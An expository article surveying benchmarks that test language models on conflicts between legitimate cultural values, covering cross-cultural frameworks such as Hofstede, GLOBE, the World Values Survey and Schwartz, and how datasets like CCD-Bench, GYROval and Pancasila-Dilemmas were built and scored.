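# Benchmarks of Conflicts Between Legitimate Cultural Values in Language Models

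## Cultural values, their conflicts and the frameworks that describe them

A cultural value dilemma is a situation in which two or more values, each accepted in some culture, recommend different actions. For example, a family may have to divide its responsibilities between an elder brother who is careless with money and a younger sister who is an accountant. If the family goes by age, he keeps the accounts, and if it goes by merit, she does. If it goes by equality between women and men, they share both the accounts and the cooking. Each answer is reasonable somewhere. Where several generations live together, an order of age prevents many disputes. Where a household lives on what its members earn, it makes sense to give each job to the person who does it best. Where women and men have the same schooling and careers, dividing work by sex or birth seems arbitrary. *CCD-Bench* (Rahman and Salam,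 2026), the leading example of a test that presents language models with such conflicts, uses the family question as its introductory example. It counts answers based on age, merit and gender equality as equally legitimate, meaning that members of at least one culture would regard each as reasonable.

A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict what comes next. Developers usually train it further on people's judgements of its replies, so that it answers questions and follows instructions. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions used to compare models under the same conditions. Most benchmarks have an answer key, but a benchmark of cultural value dilemmas has none, so researchers record which answer each model picks. They are mostly interested in the default choice, the one a model makes when the prompt names no culture or persona, because people who ask for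 advice seldom say which culture they want it from. Rahman and Salam give the example of a user asking how to email a boss to request leave. How deferential the email should be depends on norms that the user has not stated, so the model has to supply some.

Millions of people now ask such questions, and a default that leans one way could affect many of them. *PLURAL* (Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that models with a Western leaning can make the values in international users' writing more alike. It also notes that regional models often master the local language but still reflect American values, so building a model for a particular language does not necessarily help. A company or ministry that uses a foreign model in hiring or customer service may also take on foreign norms, and *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) connects this worry with several governments'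 efforts to fund their own "sovereign" models.

### Right against wrong, and right against right

In *How Good People Make Tough Choices*, Kidder separates moral temptations, where a person chooses between right and wrong, from ethical dilemmas, where a person chooses between right and right. Cheating on one's taxes is a temptation because it may be attractive but is harder to defend the more closely one examines it. Kidder's example of a dilemma is a librarian who takes a call from a man asking about the state's rape laws. A detective who has overheard the call suspects the man of a rape the night before and asks her for his name and number. It is right to help the police protect the community and also right to keep a reader's enquiry confidential, but she cannot do both.

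Whether a case is a dilemma depends on who is deciding. When Kidder was a newspaper editor, a young writer on the food page handed in a story she had copied word for word from a cookbook. She had faced a choice between right and wrong, but Kidder had to choose between justice and mercy, both of which he believed in. He finds that four such conflicts recur: truth against loyalty, the individual against the community, the short term against the long term, and justice against mercy.

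*Right vs. Right* (Yuan, Murukannaiah and Singh, 2024) applies this scheme to language models, with 1,730 dilemmas built on the four pairs. In one, a woman learns that her brother has been cheating on his wife, and must either press him to confess or keep his secret. The conflict doesn't depend on a difference between cultures. The woman cares about both values herself, as the librarian did, and Kidder holds that this makes such choices hard. Someone who cared only about confidentiality could easily have refused the detective.

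In a cultural value dilemma, the conflicting values may belong to different people, none of whom feels torn. A grandfather who has always seen duties assigned by age faces no dilemma, and neither does a couple who split everything equally. The conflict arises when someone has to advise both households, which is roughly the position of a language model with users in many countries.

In ASCD's *Resolving Ethical Dilemmas in the Classroom* (1998), Kidder asks whether the two rights in a dilemma are right for everybody, and answers with five values that he believes humanity shares: compassion, honesty, fairness, responsibility and respect. But people who share a value can still interpret it differently. All the families above could agree that duties should be fair and still disagree about whether fairness means seniority, merit or equal shares.

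Kidder's test for a true dilemma also works poorly across cultures. He suggests checking whether a case fits one of his four pairs, and says that a case that fits none of them is usually a matter of right and wrong. The conflict between age and merit fits none of the four comfortably, yet it would be odd to conclude that one side must be wrong. Designers of cultural tests can keep his distinction between dilemma and temptation, but they need a different list of values, and they have mostly borrowed one from cross-cultural research.

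### Four frameworks from cross-cultural research

The oldest of the borrowed frameworks began with a personnel survey. In the 1970s the Dutch social psychologist Geert Hofstede had more than 100,000 questionnaires from employees of IBM subsidiaries in 40 countries. He first looked for patterns among individuals and had little success. The answers made much more sense, he recalls in BBVA OpenMind's *The concept of culture*, once he compared the average answers of whole countries. From this work came the value dimension, a scale on which researchers compare societies. The current version of Hofstede's model has six, each running roughly from 0 to 100:

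- power distance, or how far people accept that power is unequal;
- uncertainty avoidance, which concerns unease about an unknown future;
- individualism against collectivism;
- masculinity against femininity, which concerns the emotional roles a society expects of men and women;
- long-term against short-term orientation;
- indulgence against restraint.

People in countries with high power distance tend to show more respect for elders, so they should be more familiar with dividing family duties by age.

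CCD-Bench uses the GLOBE (Global Leadership and Organizational Behavior Effectiveness) framework. Robert House founded the GLOBE programme in 1991 to study how culture affects leadership. According to GLOBE's *An overview of the 2004 study*, researchers questioned over 17,000 middle managers in 62 societies and scored each society on nine dimensions. Power distance and uncertainty avoidance keep Hofstede's names. GLOBE has two scales for collectivism where Hofstede has one. Institutional collectivism concerns collective action and sharing resources, and in-group collectivism concerns pride in and loyalty to one's family or organisation. The other five dimensions are performance orientation (rewarding excellence), future orientation (planning and saving), humane orientation (rewarding kindness and generosity), assertiveness and gender egalitarianism.

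GLOBE also sorts the societies into ten cultural clusters: Nordic Europe, Germanic Europe, Latin Europe, Eastern Europe, Confucian Asia, Southern Asia, the Anglo countries, Latin America, Sub-Saharan Africa, and the Middle East together with North Africa. The scores came from managers in telecommunications, food and banking, as MIT Sloan Management Review's *Cross-Cultural Lessons in Leadership* reports. Farmers, pensioners and people who run a household full-time were not included, though a question about family duties concerns them at least as much as managers.

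GLOBE scored every dimension twice. Its "practices" scores record how managers see their society as it is, and its "values" scores record how they think it should be. The two can come apart. Managers may report that men hold most of the authority in their society and add that this ought to change, in which case the society scores low on gender egalitarianism as a practice and higher as a value. Anyone who wants to write the typical answer of that society to the family question must then decide whether to describe how families there live or what people there would defend. Power distance makes the problem acute, because GLOBE counts it among the dimensions that are undesirable everywhere. An answer that defers to rank may be true to a society's practices and still not be one that its own managers would recommend. Rahman and Salam name the distinction between practices and values as one reason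 for choosing GLOBE. (Hofstede also contrasts practices with values, but by practices he means the visible symbols, heroes and rituals of a culture.)

A third framework comes from the World Values Survey, which has questioned the public in waves since the early 1980s. The eighth wave began in January 2024, with fieldwork planned through 2026, according to the Center for Political Studies' *WVS World Values Survey*. The political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel reduced the differences between societies to two axes. According to World Values Survey's *WVS Cultural Map* (2023), the axis from traditional to secular-rational values measures how large a role religious doctrine plays in a society, and the axis from survival to self-expression values measures how free people are of obligations to kin when they plan their lives. The second axis is directly relevant to the family question.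 Institute for Futures Studies' *World Values Survey* adds respect for authority to the traditional end of the first axis.

The data behind this map cover a much wider range of people than GLOBE, which surveyed managers. Agarwal and colleagues describe a recent release that combines the World Values Survey with its European counterpart and includes 156,658 respondents in 92 countries and territories, with samples meant to represent each nation. As populations grow richer and better educated, they tend to move towards the secular and self-expressive ends of the map's axes. The World Values Survey, which publishes the map, calls this movement an "emancipatory moral progression". A benchmark that treats both ends of an axis as legitimate uses the map's measurements without adopting that judgement.

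The psychologist Shalom Schwartz started from persons. Schwartz, in *Basic Human Values*, derives ten values from what human beings need as organisms, as partners in social interaction and as members of groups that have to survive:

| Value | What a person who holds it seeks |
|---|---|
| Self-direction | Independent thought and action |
| Stimulation | Excitement, novelty and challenge |
| Hedonism | Pleasure for oneself |
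| Achievement | Success by social standards |
| Power | Status, and control over people and resources |
| Security | Safety and stability |
| Conformity | Restraint of impulses that would upset others or break norms |
| Tradition | Respect for the customs of one's culture or religion |
| Benevolence | The welfare of people close to oneself |
| Universalism | Tolerance and protection for all people and for nature |

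Schwartz arranges the ten values in a circle. Neighbouring values are compatible, and the further apart two values are, the more an action in pursuit of one tends to obstruct the other. For example, seeking success for oneself tends to get in the way of helping others. *Understanding values* (Schwartz, 2022) describes two broad oppositions that organise the circle: openness to change against conservation, and self-enhancement (concern for one's own success) against self-transcendence (concern for the welfare of others). People differ widely in how they rank the ten values, but samples from 67 nations support the same pattern of conflicts. The list also looks fairly complete. Researchers in 18 countries added items they thought were missing from the survey, and the analyses found no eleventh value.

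In these terms, the family that decides by age appeals to tradition and conformity, the one that decides by merit to achievement, and the one that decides by equality to universalism. The theory is useful to test designers because it predicts which values will conflict, while the other three frameworks mainly describe the values that societies hold.

### Averages, persons and scores that do not convert

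Hofstede's dimensions, GLOBE's dimensions and the positions on the Inglehart–Welzel map describe populations, not the individuals in them. Sociologists call inferring a person's character from their society's score the ecological fallacy. Hofstede explains in the BBVA OpenMind essay that the inference fails because answers to the questions that make up a national dimension correlate across country averages but usually not across individuals, where the correlation is sometimes reversed. The mistake is common. A review he cites listed 180 studies that used his framework, 100 of which had applied the dimensions to individuals. In *Hofstede and Migliore*, a published exchange, he criticizes an article for counting 216 participants when, as a cross-cultural study, it had a sample of two. He adds that a country's score is meaningful only in comparison with other countries' scores.

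Schwartz's ten values are the exception because they describe individuals. Researchers can average them over a national sample. However, Schwartz developed a separate theory with seven orientations for comparing cultures, because he did not think a culture was an individual personality on a larger scale.

The averages are still informative, because a person's answers taken together are a good indication of where that person lives. Agarwal and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the survey answers of 500 people, 100 from each of five countries, and it identified the right country for 89.4 percent of them, compared with 20 percent for guessing. But knowing that somebody lives in Japan is much weaker evidence of what that person thinks about dividing the housework. A "Nordic" or "Confucian Asian" answer in a benchmark therefore describes, at best, a rough tendency, and many people in the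 region would reject it.

Researchers cannot convert a score from one framework into a score from another. Didenko and colleagues make this point about the Hofstede, Schwartz and Inglehart–Welzel frameworks. For example, a position on Schwartz's self-direction has no corresponding point on Inglehart–Welzel's axis from religious to secular values. Two frameworks can also use the same name for different things. Geert Hofstede's *The 6D model of national culture* says that uncertainty avoidance concerns anxiety about the unknown and has nothing to do with following rules, while GLOBE defines it as reliance on norms, rules and procedures to make the future more predictable. A calm society with many rules would score low by Hofstede's definition and high by GLOBE's.

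Scores from different scales may still rise and fall together. Hofstede reports that anxious countries tend to have more laws, and that individualism accounts for 39 percent of the differences between countries in average extraversion, but an individualism score is not a measure of extraversion. He compares the social world to a cake that people can cut in different ways for different purposes. Researchers have to test separately where a model falls between survival and self-expression, even if they know it leans towards individualism on Hofstede's scale.

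## How value dilemmas differ from tests of cultural knowledge

Unlike cultural value dilemmas, most cultural tests of language models have an answer key. In a knowledge-based benchmark, researchers ask a model what people in a culture do, believe or know, and mark each answer right or wrong. Researchers also have a reference for marking answers when they ask models to judge conduct by a norm, predict survey results or assess the values in a text.

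### One custom as three questions

In Egypt, a polite guest leaves a little food on the plate to show appreciation and signal that there was plenty. *NormAd* (Rao, Yerukola and colleagues, 2024) takes this rule from the Cultural Atlas, an Australian guide to the world's customs. A researcher could base three quite different questions on the rule.

A test of cultural knowledge might ask how a dinner guest in Egypt politely shows that there was enough to eat. The correct answer is to leave a little food, so a model that chooses emptying the plate is wrong about Egyptian custom.

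A prediction question would ask what percentage of adults in Egypt think a guest should leave some food. If a survey finds that 70 percent do, a model that answers 65 is more accurate than one that answers 40. The researcher only has to count what people said, not decide whether leaving food is good manners.

In one example of a value dilemma, a couple is deciding how to teach their daughter to behave as a guest. One grandmother wants her to leave a little food, so that the hosts know they were generous. The other wants her to finish everything, because wasting food is wrong. Facts about one country's customs don't settle what the parents should teach her, since the family could live anywhere. A survey could establish how many parents would side with each grandmother, but a model that sided with the smaller group would not have made a mistake, because both answers are legitimate.

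The main kinds of cultural test differ along these lines:

| Task | What counts as correct | What a high score means |
|---|---|---|
| Recall a fact or custom | The answer that local people gave or agreed on | The model knows common customs |
| Judge whether conduct is acceptable | The verdict that follows from a documented norm | The model can apply a norm, or work it out from the country's name |
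| Predict how a population answers a survey | The answers that people gave | The model knows how opinion is distributed |
| Judge the values in a text | The verdict of annotators who follow written guidelines | The model judges as those annotators do |
| Choose between legitimate answers | Nothing | The model often picks one culture's answer, which is neither good nor bad |

### Keys that come from local people

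For *CulturalBench*, Chiu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) asked people to write questions about daily life in their own countries, such as what Singaporeans use to reserve a seat (a packet of tissues). Five annotators from the relevant country or region then answered each question and could choose more than one option. The researchers kept a question only if at least four of the five agreed on an answer. Of more than 3,000 questions, 1,696 remained, covering 45 countries and regions.

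The rule therefore removed over two-fifths of the questions. In some cases the annotators didn't know the answer. For instance, people in England could not answer questions about Welsh customs, so the researchers passed those questions on to people in Wales. Other discarded questions probably concerned matters on which people in the same country differ. It makes sense to drop those from a test of knowledge, but someone writing dilemmas would start with them.

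CulturalBench has an Easy form, in which the model picks one of four options, and a Hard form, in which it judges each option true or false and gets credit only if all four judgements are right. Pure guessing succeeds 25 percent of the time on the Easy form and 6.25 percent on the Hard form. People score 92.4 percent. The best of the 29 models that Chiu and colleagues tested, OpenAI's o1 from 2024, scored 89.6 percent on the Easy form and about 61 percent on the Hard form. Models did worst on the 142 questions with several correct answers, averaging 20.9 percent compared with 49.6 percent on the rest. For example, a model may correctly accept that people in China eat with chopsticks but wrongly reject that they also eat with spoons.

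Myung, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *BLEnD*, handled disagreement in the opposite way. They asked five people in each of 16 countries and regions 500 questions, such as what snack is common for preschool children. Reviewers removed answers that made no sense, and every remaining answer counted as correct, even if only one person gave it. On average, only about three of the five people gave the most common answer. Including translations and multiple-choice versions, BLEnD has about 52,600 question-answer pairs in 13 languages. Models at the time scored an average of 79.2 percent on questions about the United States in English and 12.2 percent on questions about Ethiopia in Amharic.

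In BLEnD's multiple-choice questions, the wrong options are answers that people in other countries gave. A snack may be wrong for Ethiopia and right for Greece, so nobody could mark the answer if the question didn't name the country. Each of CCD-Bench's 2,182 dilemmas comes with ten answers, one for each GLOBE cluster, but the model has to pick one without being told which culture to answer for. These dilemmas also put values in conflict, which a choice between snacks seldom does.

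The most recent scores come from *Global PIQA* (2025), a test of everyday common sense that more than 350 researchers from over 65 countries wrote and checked. It has 100 examples for each of 136 language varieties, and about 60 percent of the examples refer to local foods, customs or traditions. Each example offers two solutions, one of them unambiguously correct, so random guessing would average 50 percent. Some of the closed models tested, which include GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, average over 90 percent. The best open-weight model, Gemma 4 31B, averages 84.9 percent.

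Scores in some languages are far below these averages. No model gets more than 59 percent in Burushaski, a language of northern Pakistan, or more than 63 percent in Meitei Manipuri. A second set of questions, with little local content and the same wording in every language, helps to explain why. In Lingala, the best result is 92 percent on these shared questions but only 72 percent on the local ones, which suggests that the model can read the language but has learned less about life where people speak it. The comparison is rough because the local questions are harder in some languages than in others.

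### Keys that come from norms, surveys and guidelines

Knowing a custom is different from recognising when someone has broken it. NormAd gives a model a description of a situation, and the model classifies someone's conduct as acceptable, unacceptable or neither. In one situation, Michael eagerly empties his plate at a friend's dinner party to show how much he enjoyed the meal. The correct answer for Egypt is "unacceptable". Rao and colleagues used GPT-4 to write 2,633 such situations from documented norms in 75 countries, and three people checked each situation in a sample of 300.

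The prompt gives the model the norm itself, the country and a general value such as appreciation of the host's effort, or only the country. When the prompt stated the norm, the best models of 2024 scored below 82 percent, while people scored 95.6 percent. With only the country and the value, the models fell below 60 percent, while people in a small trial stayed above 90 percent. Stating the norm turns the task into reading comprehension, because the model only has to recognize that Michael broke the stated rule. A model could do this perfectly and still advise another guest to break the rule by finishing everything.

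Zhao, Mondal and colleagues (2024), in *WorldValuesBench*, turned the seventh wave of the World Values Survey into more than 20 million examples. Each example combines facts about a respondent, such as country and education, with a question and that person's answer. To score a model, they compare the distribution of its answers with the distribution of people's answers. They rescale the answers to run from 0 to 1 and calculate the Wasserstein distance:

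W₁(U, V) = ∫₀¹ |U(x) − V(x)| dx

Here U(x) is the share of people whose answer is x or lower, and V(x) is the same share for the model. The distance measures how far answers would have to move along the scale, on average, to turn one distribution into the other. For a question with two answers, it is the difference between the human and model percentages for either answer. If 70 percent of Egyptians would leave some food and the model's answers imply 50 percent, the distance is 0.2. GPT-3.5 Turbo, now a very old model, came within 0.2 on 75 percent of the 36 questions in the trial and within 0.1 on a third of them.

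A close match to survey responses does not make an answer morally right. *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (2026), which uses the same survey, warns against treating the matched responses as a social ideal. A model can also predict the most common answer and still misrepresent a population. *The Limits of Simulated Societies* (2026) found that models reached 88 to 90 percent accuracy on a question where nearly everyone agrees, although their answers varied less than a quarter as much as people's did. This low variation is harmless when a population is almost unanimous, but on a disputed question it leaves out minority views. Pothugunta and Lalor (2026) found that in ten countries, models often fail to reproduce an existing consensus or greatly exaggerate it.

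*Towards Cross-lingual Values Judgment* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces X-Value, the test closest to dilemmas in subject. It consists of 4,750 questions and answers about public issues in 14 languages, and the model must classify the values in each answer as appropriate or inappropriate. Annotators first decided whether each issue was one of consensus or one of pluralism, where no single moral or legal standard applies. On consensus issues, an answer fails if it departs from the accepted position or excuses misconduct. On pluralism issues, it fails if it ignores local laws and sensitivities, leaves out important viewpoints or pushes one side. Five language models then rechecked the answers that had passed, and the annotators reviewed any answer that at least four models flagged.

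X-Value has an answer key even for issues on which cultures disagree, because it rewards balance. A reply that simply told the parents to teach their daughter to finish her plate might well fail for being one-sided. In CCD-Bench, such a reply would be legitimate, and the model could not give a balanced one because it has to pick one of the listed answers.

### Measuring without a key

Researchers can't usefully score value dilemmas against an answer key. If they counted every legitimate answer as correct, every model would score 100 percent, including one that picked at random. If they counted only the Nordic answer as correct, they would be measuring agreement with Nordic Europe, a standard they had chosen themselves. They can instead report selection shares, the percentage of dilemmas in which a model picks the answer written for each cultural cluster. With ten options, random picking would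 give each cluster about 10 percent. A good model should beat random guessing on CulturalBench, but there is no reason it should pick any cluster more or less than 10 percent of the time on value dilemmas.

Several routine benchmark checks depend on an answer key. The human score of 92.4 percent on CulturalBench, for example, shows that people can answer the questions and that models had room to improve. People can also respond to dilemmas, but their choices offer only a comparison, not a ceiling. Another check identifies faulty questions. If the strongest models and well-informed people all miss the same item, the key is probably wrong. This check does not work for dilemmas, because they have no correct answer.

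Shortcuts are also harder to detect in value dilemmas than in tests of knowledge. Chiu and colleagues tested whether models could answer the Easy questions without understanding them. They ignored each question and used a numerical measure of similarity in meaning to pick the option closest to the country's name. This got 40.4 percent right, well above the 25 percent expected from guessing, which showed that the multiple-choice format revealed too much about the answers. Suppose that a model given dilemmas tends to pick whichever answer mentions a discussion, and that the Nordic answers mention discussions most often. The result would look like a preference for Nordic values, and there would be no suspiciously high score to prompt anyone to look further.

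Didenko and colleagues argue that without correct answers, a measurement is meaningful only if it stays stable when incidental things change, such as the role the model plays, the topic or the language of the prompt. They therefore check whether the ranking of models stays the same across these changes. Stability is necessary, but it can't fully replace accuracy, because a measurement can be consistently wrong. For example, a model that always prefers answers with discussions in them would also give stable results.

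Didenko and colleagues distinguish items that a model can get wrong from items that it cannot, and they show that a single dataset may contain both. MoralChoice, a collection of moral scenarios, has 687 cases in which annotators largely agreed on the better action and 680 in which they did not. The first group resembles Kidder's moral temptations and could have an answer key. STONIC, a 2026 benchmark of model values, uses only the 680 ambiguous cases.

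### Knowing a norm and following it

People know many norms they do not follow. *Whose Norms?* therefore asked participants from five countries both what they would do in each scenario and what most people would consider socially appropriate. Most research on language models and everyday norms covers only the second question, on which models can do very well.

*AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 555 scenarios that combine a behaviour with a situation, such as laughing at a job interview or reading in church. Americans had rated how appropriate each was on a scale from 0 to 9. GPT-4.5's estimates were closer to the average ratings than any of the 555 participants' own ratings were. Later in 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro did better than 98.7 percent of participants and GPT-5 better than 97.8 percent.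 The models made some odd mistakes, such as GPT-4.5's estimate of 3.0 for waving to a friend in one's own room, which people rated 7.7.

The model had to estimate an average while each participant gave a personal rating, so the comparison was not quite even. In 2026, *Large language models outperform humans at estimating society's everyday norms* removed this difference by asking 320 people to estimate the norms as well. The six models still clearly outperformed the average person.

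Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2026), in *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*, asked GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to estimate the average ratings of 150 scenarios in 90 societies, and compared the estimates with a survey of more than 25,000 people. The models' estimates differed between societies less than half as much as the survey ratings did. The models were also poor at telling which societies accept a given behaviour more than others. The correlation between their estimates and the survey averaged 0.23 to 0.33, where 1 would be a perfect match. They did better on kissing and flirting than on ordinary behaviour such as talking or reading a newspaper.

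The survey's samples were not representative, and 70 percent of the participants in a typical society were students. This probably doesn't explain the errors, since GPT-5 did hardly any better when the researchers asked it about students and compared its estimates with students' ratings.

The two sets of findings are compatible. Within one country, a model can do well largely by relying on judgements that hold almost everywhere, such as that reading in a park is more acceptable than fighting in a church. Comparing countries requires information about how they differ on the same behaviour, and value dilemmas depend on such differences. Excellent results on American norms are therefore weak evidence that a model can identify what separates one culture's answer from another's.

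A model may have cultural knowledge but not use it. Eriksson and colleagues also asked for ratings without naming a society. Three of the four models then gave ratings closest to those they had given for the United States, and for the fourth the United States came second. The real American ratings were not an especially close match, ranking between 4th and 24th among the 90 societies. The models' default ratings thus resembled their own estimates for the United States, although they gave different ratings when the prompt named another country. *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models* (2026) similarly found that models often have the right local knowledge but do not apply it unless the prompt names the culture, with a gap larger than 10 percent in most of the models.

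A model that knows a culture's norms will therefore not necessarily follow them. It may answer every factual question about Egyptian table manners correctly and still tell the parents to teach their daughter to finish her plate. It may also give one answer when predicting what people would say and another when advising one of them. *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* put 101 survey questions to GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and two other models. The prompts asked the models to respond to a user from a given country, to play a person from that country or to predict how people there would answer. The answers changed substantially with the framing, and did not always move closer to what people in the country had said.

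Conversely, a model that chooses against a culture's norms may still know them. *The Culture Within* (2026) examined how three open models, from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, respond to real cultural norms. When the prompt stated a norm without naming a country, the models sometimes rejected it, and all three described norms about gender roles as outdated stereotypes. When the prompt added the country, they accepted the norms they had rejected. Ignorance is an unlikely explanation, because the prompt stated the norm both times. Ignorance also explains less in CCD-Bench, because Rahman and Salam put the culturally relevant information into the prompt. A model doesn't need to remember that some hosts like to see food left on the plate if one of the answers says so. But it may not understand why anyone would find that answer reasonable, so a lack of knowledge could still affect its choice.

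To separate ignorance from preference, researchers have to test a model's knowledge and behaviour on the same custom. *The "Knowledge-Behavior Gap" in Cultural Taboo Safety of Large Language Models* (2026) does this for taboos, using GPT-4o-mini and Qwen3-8B. It sorts the results into four groups by whether the model recognises the taboo and whether it behaves safely. In some cases, the model recognises the taboo but breaks it anyway. In others, it doesn't recognise the taboo but happens to refuse the request, so appropriate behaviour doesn't prove knowledge.

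The same method would work for dilemmas, but researchers would have to interpret the results differently. A model that recognises a taboo and then causes offence has failed, because respecting the taboo is the right outcome in that test. In the dilemma, both answers are legitimate, so a model that knows why some guests leave food has not failed if it still advises the daughter to finish her plate.

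## How the dilemmas and their answers are written

The wording of questions and answers matters even more than usual when a test has no answer key. If one culture's answer sounds sensible and another's sounds like a caricature, a model's choice between them reveals little about its values. In all the main benchmarks of value dilemmas, a language model wrote the answers and people then reviewed them.

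### Questions with two answers

*CDEval* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) set a pattern that later designers followed. Earlier researchers had given models questionnaires made for people, such as Hofstede's own survey, which has only 24 questions. Wang and colleagues wanted enough questions to compare models across many topics. Each question in *CDEval* concerns one of Hofstede's six dimensions and one of seven domains (family, education, work, wellness, lifestyle, arts and science), and has two answers, one for each end of the dimension.

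GPT-4 then wrote the questions. A typical prompt asked for five questions about individualism versus collectivism in teaching methods. Later prompts asked for three at a time and included randomly chosen earlier questions as examples, which made the new questions more varied. They also specified which end of the dimension each answer should represent.

Finally, research students in the group checked that every question fitted its dimension and domain and that the two answers clearly pointed in different directions. They also corrected some of the wording. The finished set has 2,953 questions, between 452 and 530 for each dimension. Here are two of them:

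| Dimension | Question | One answer | The other answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individualism against collectivism | "In your perspective, which method of evaluation is more effective in schools?" | "Each student should be evaluated individually on their personal performance." | "The entire class should be evaluated collectively on overall group achievement." |
| Uncertainty avoidance | "How detailed would you like the itinerary of your trip to be?" | "I prefer a detailed plan with specific dates, times, and locations." | "I like to leave my travel plans open-ended with a lot of flexibility." |

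All four answers are reasonable, but some other published examples are less balanced. One question on indulgence asks for a view of recreational activities that "promote the joy of life and free expression". In one answer the speaker welcomes them, and in the other the speaker finds them usually excessive. The question already describes the activities favourably, so a model might pick the first answer without being especially indulgent.

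For GYROval, Didenko and colleagues kept the seven domains and the two-answer format but replaced Hofstede's dimensions with the two axes of the Inglehart–Welzel map. They divided the axis from sacred to secular values into the facets of agnosticism, relativism, scepticism and defiance, and the axis from obedient to emancipative values into autonomy, choice, equality and voice. They also gave the model four roles, in which it advises someone, acts as an agent, chooses on a person's behalf or judges another person's behaviour.

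An item about speaking up at work could take several forms. In one, an employee asks the model whether to object to a plan in front of the whole team. In another, the employee has already objected, and the model has to say whether that was right.

GYROval is fully crossed, with one item for each combination of its 7 themes, 4 roles and 8 facets, or 224 items in total. Each theme has 32 items, eight for each role, so the roles carry equal weight in every theme's average. If most items about work asked the model to act as an agent, while most items about the family asked it to judge somebody, and the model gave more emancipative answers about the family, nobody could tell whether the topic or the role was responsible. The design also allows a fair comparison of roles, with 56 items each, and of facets, with 28 each.

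The drawback is that each combination has only one item. If a model gives a strange answer to the item that combines science, the agent role and defiance, the cause may be the combination or the item's wording.

Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote the items. Three experts reviewed a first batch and accepted 91, which served as examples for generating the rest. The experts screened the new items the same way. Didenko and colleagues wanted situations that differed from published survey questions, because models may have memorised those questions during training. This meant giving up wording that survey researchers had already tested on people.

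The topics and roles are carefully balanced, but the order and wording of the answers are not. An automated check could identify the secular or emancipative answer in 141 items, and that answer came second in 129 of them. The second answers are also slightly longer, averaging about 73 characters compared with 68, and contain nearly twice as many hedging expressions. A model that tends to choose cautious wording could therefore appear more secular and emancipative than it is.

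### From two answers to ten

Two answers are enough to represent the ends of one dimension, but GLOBE's ten clusters differ on nine dimensions. For CCD-Bench, Rahman and Salam replaced the answers to CDEval's questions. They also removed the questions that required a choice between two options, which left 2,204 of the original 2,953.

OpenAI's o3, a 2025 model that reasons through a problem before answering, wrote all ten answers to each question in response to a single request. The request contained ten "cultural identities", each made up of the anonymised GLOBE results for one cluster. For each identity, o3 had to write one sentence of advice that did not mention the identity's culture and one sentence that justified the advice using GLOBE's values. Rahman and Salam asked for the justification because it helps a model keep its advice consistent with the identity.

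A "Nordic" answer in CCD-Bench is o3's inference about what a society with the Nordic scores would recommend. For example, if a cluster has high power distance and strong in-group collectivism, and the question is how schools should assess pupils, o3 might answer that the teacher should decide and should speak to the parents first. That answer would fit the scores, but schools in those countries may work quite differently, because the scores don't describe schools.

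Writing all ten answers in one go helps o3 make them differ. It may also lead o3 to exaggerate the differences, since two clusters with nearly the same scores still need distinct answers.

Even so, o3 sometimes wrote almost the same sentence for two clusters. To find such pairs, Rahman and Salam broke each answer into overlapping sequences of three units, known as shingles, and calculated the Jaccard similarity:

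J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

A and B are the sets of shingles in the two answers. The formula divides the number of shingles that appear in both answers by the number that appear in at least one. The result is 0 if the answers share no shingles and 1 if they share all of them.

For example, take the answers "Let the eldest child keep the family accounts" and "Let the eldest child keep the household accounts". If a shingle is three consecutive words, each answer has six. Four of them appear in both answers: "let the eldest", "the eldest child", "eldest child keep" and "child keep the". Each answer also has two shingles of its own, so there are eight different shingles altogether, and the similarity is 4/8 = 0.5.

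Whenever two answers to the same question had a similarity above 0.70, o3 rewrote one of them, making at most two attempts. The answers to 22 questions were still too similar, so Rahman and Salam dropped those questions and kept the other 2,182. Each question has ten answers, which form 45 pairs, for a total of 98,190 pairs. Their average similarity is 0.123, estimated with MinHash, a method that quickly approximates Jaccard similarity without comparing every shingle.

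A limit of 0.70 is lenient for single sentences. The two answers about the accounts would pass even though they give the same advice. They would also pass if shingles were three letters long instead of three words, with a similarity of 0.64. "The firstborn should look after the money" gives the same advice again but shares no three-word shingle with either answer. Rahman and Salam report that the pairs they read below the limit kept meaningful cultural differences. Still, the measure detects only repeated wording, and they relied on a human reviewer to judge whether the answers differed in meaning.

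### Dilemmas from a year of news

Most of CDEval's questions could be set almost anywhere, but Supryadi, Irfan and colleagues (2026) wanted dilemmas that had come up in one country, so they took those in *Pancasila-Dilemmas* from Indonesian news. Pancasila, Indonesia's official ideology, has five principles: belief in one God, humanity, national unity, democracy and social justice.

| Step | What remained |
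|---|---|
| Collect the titles that the news site Kompas published in 2024 | 279,362 titles |
| Remove titles with wording similar to another title | 9,155 titles |
| Have GPT-4o select titles that suggest a dilemma | 2,075 articles |
| Have GPT-4o turn each article into a question with four answers | 2,075 questions |
| Have two native speakers reject or correct faulty questions | 1,834 questions |

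Removing similar titles shrank the set far more than filtering for dilemmas did. Supryadi and colleagues also used MinHash, but with a threshold of 0.2, chosen to give a varied collection of manageable size. Two eight-word titles that share a five-word phrase have a similarity of 0.33 with word-based shingles, which is above that threshold. A conflict that made the news every week in similar words might therefore leave only a few titles. The final set covers a variety of dilemmas but does not show how often each kind arises.

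GPT-4o classified articles as containing a dilemma or not, using only their titles. The researchers had labelled 300 titles by hand, and the prompt included four of these as examples. A title qualified if it suggested a conflict, controversy or debate involving Pancasila values, but not if it only reported a fact or announcement. Family quarrels settled in private seldom produce such titles, so public disputes probably dominate the set. Of the 1,834 questions, 552 are about democracy and only 92 about religion.

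For each selected article, GPT-4o wrote a neutral summary in Indonesian and replaced the names of people and places with general roles, such as "villagers". It then wrote a question that puts the reader in the decision-maker's position. Its instructions were to write four plausible answers that reflect a clash of Pancasila values, none of them clearly right or wrong. The native speakers accepted 1,713 of the questions unchanged, asked for changes to 121 and rejected 241.

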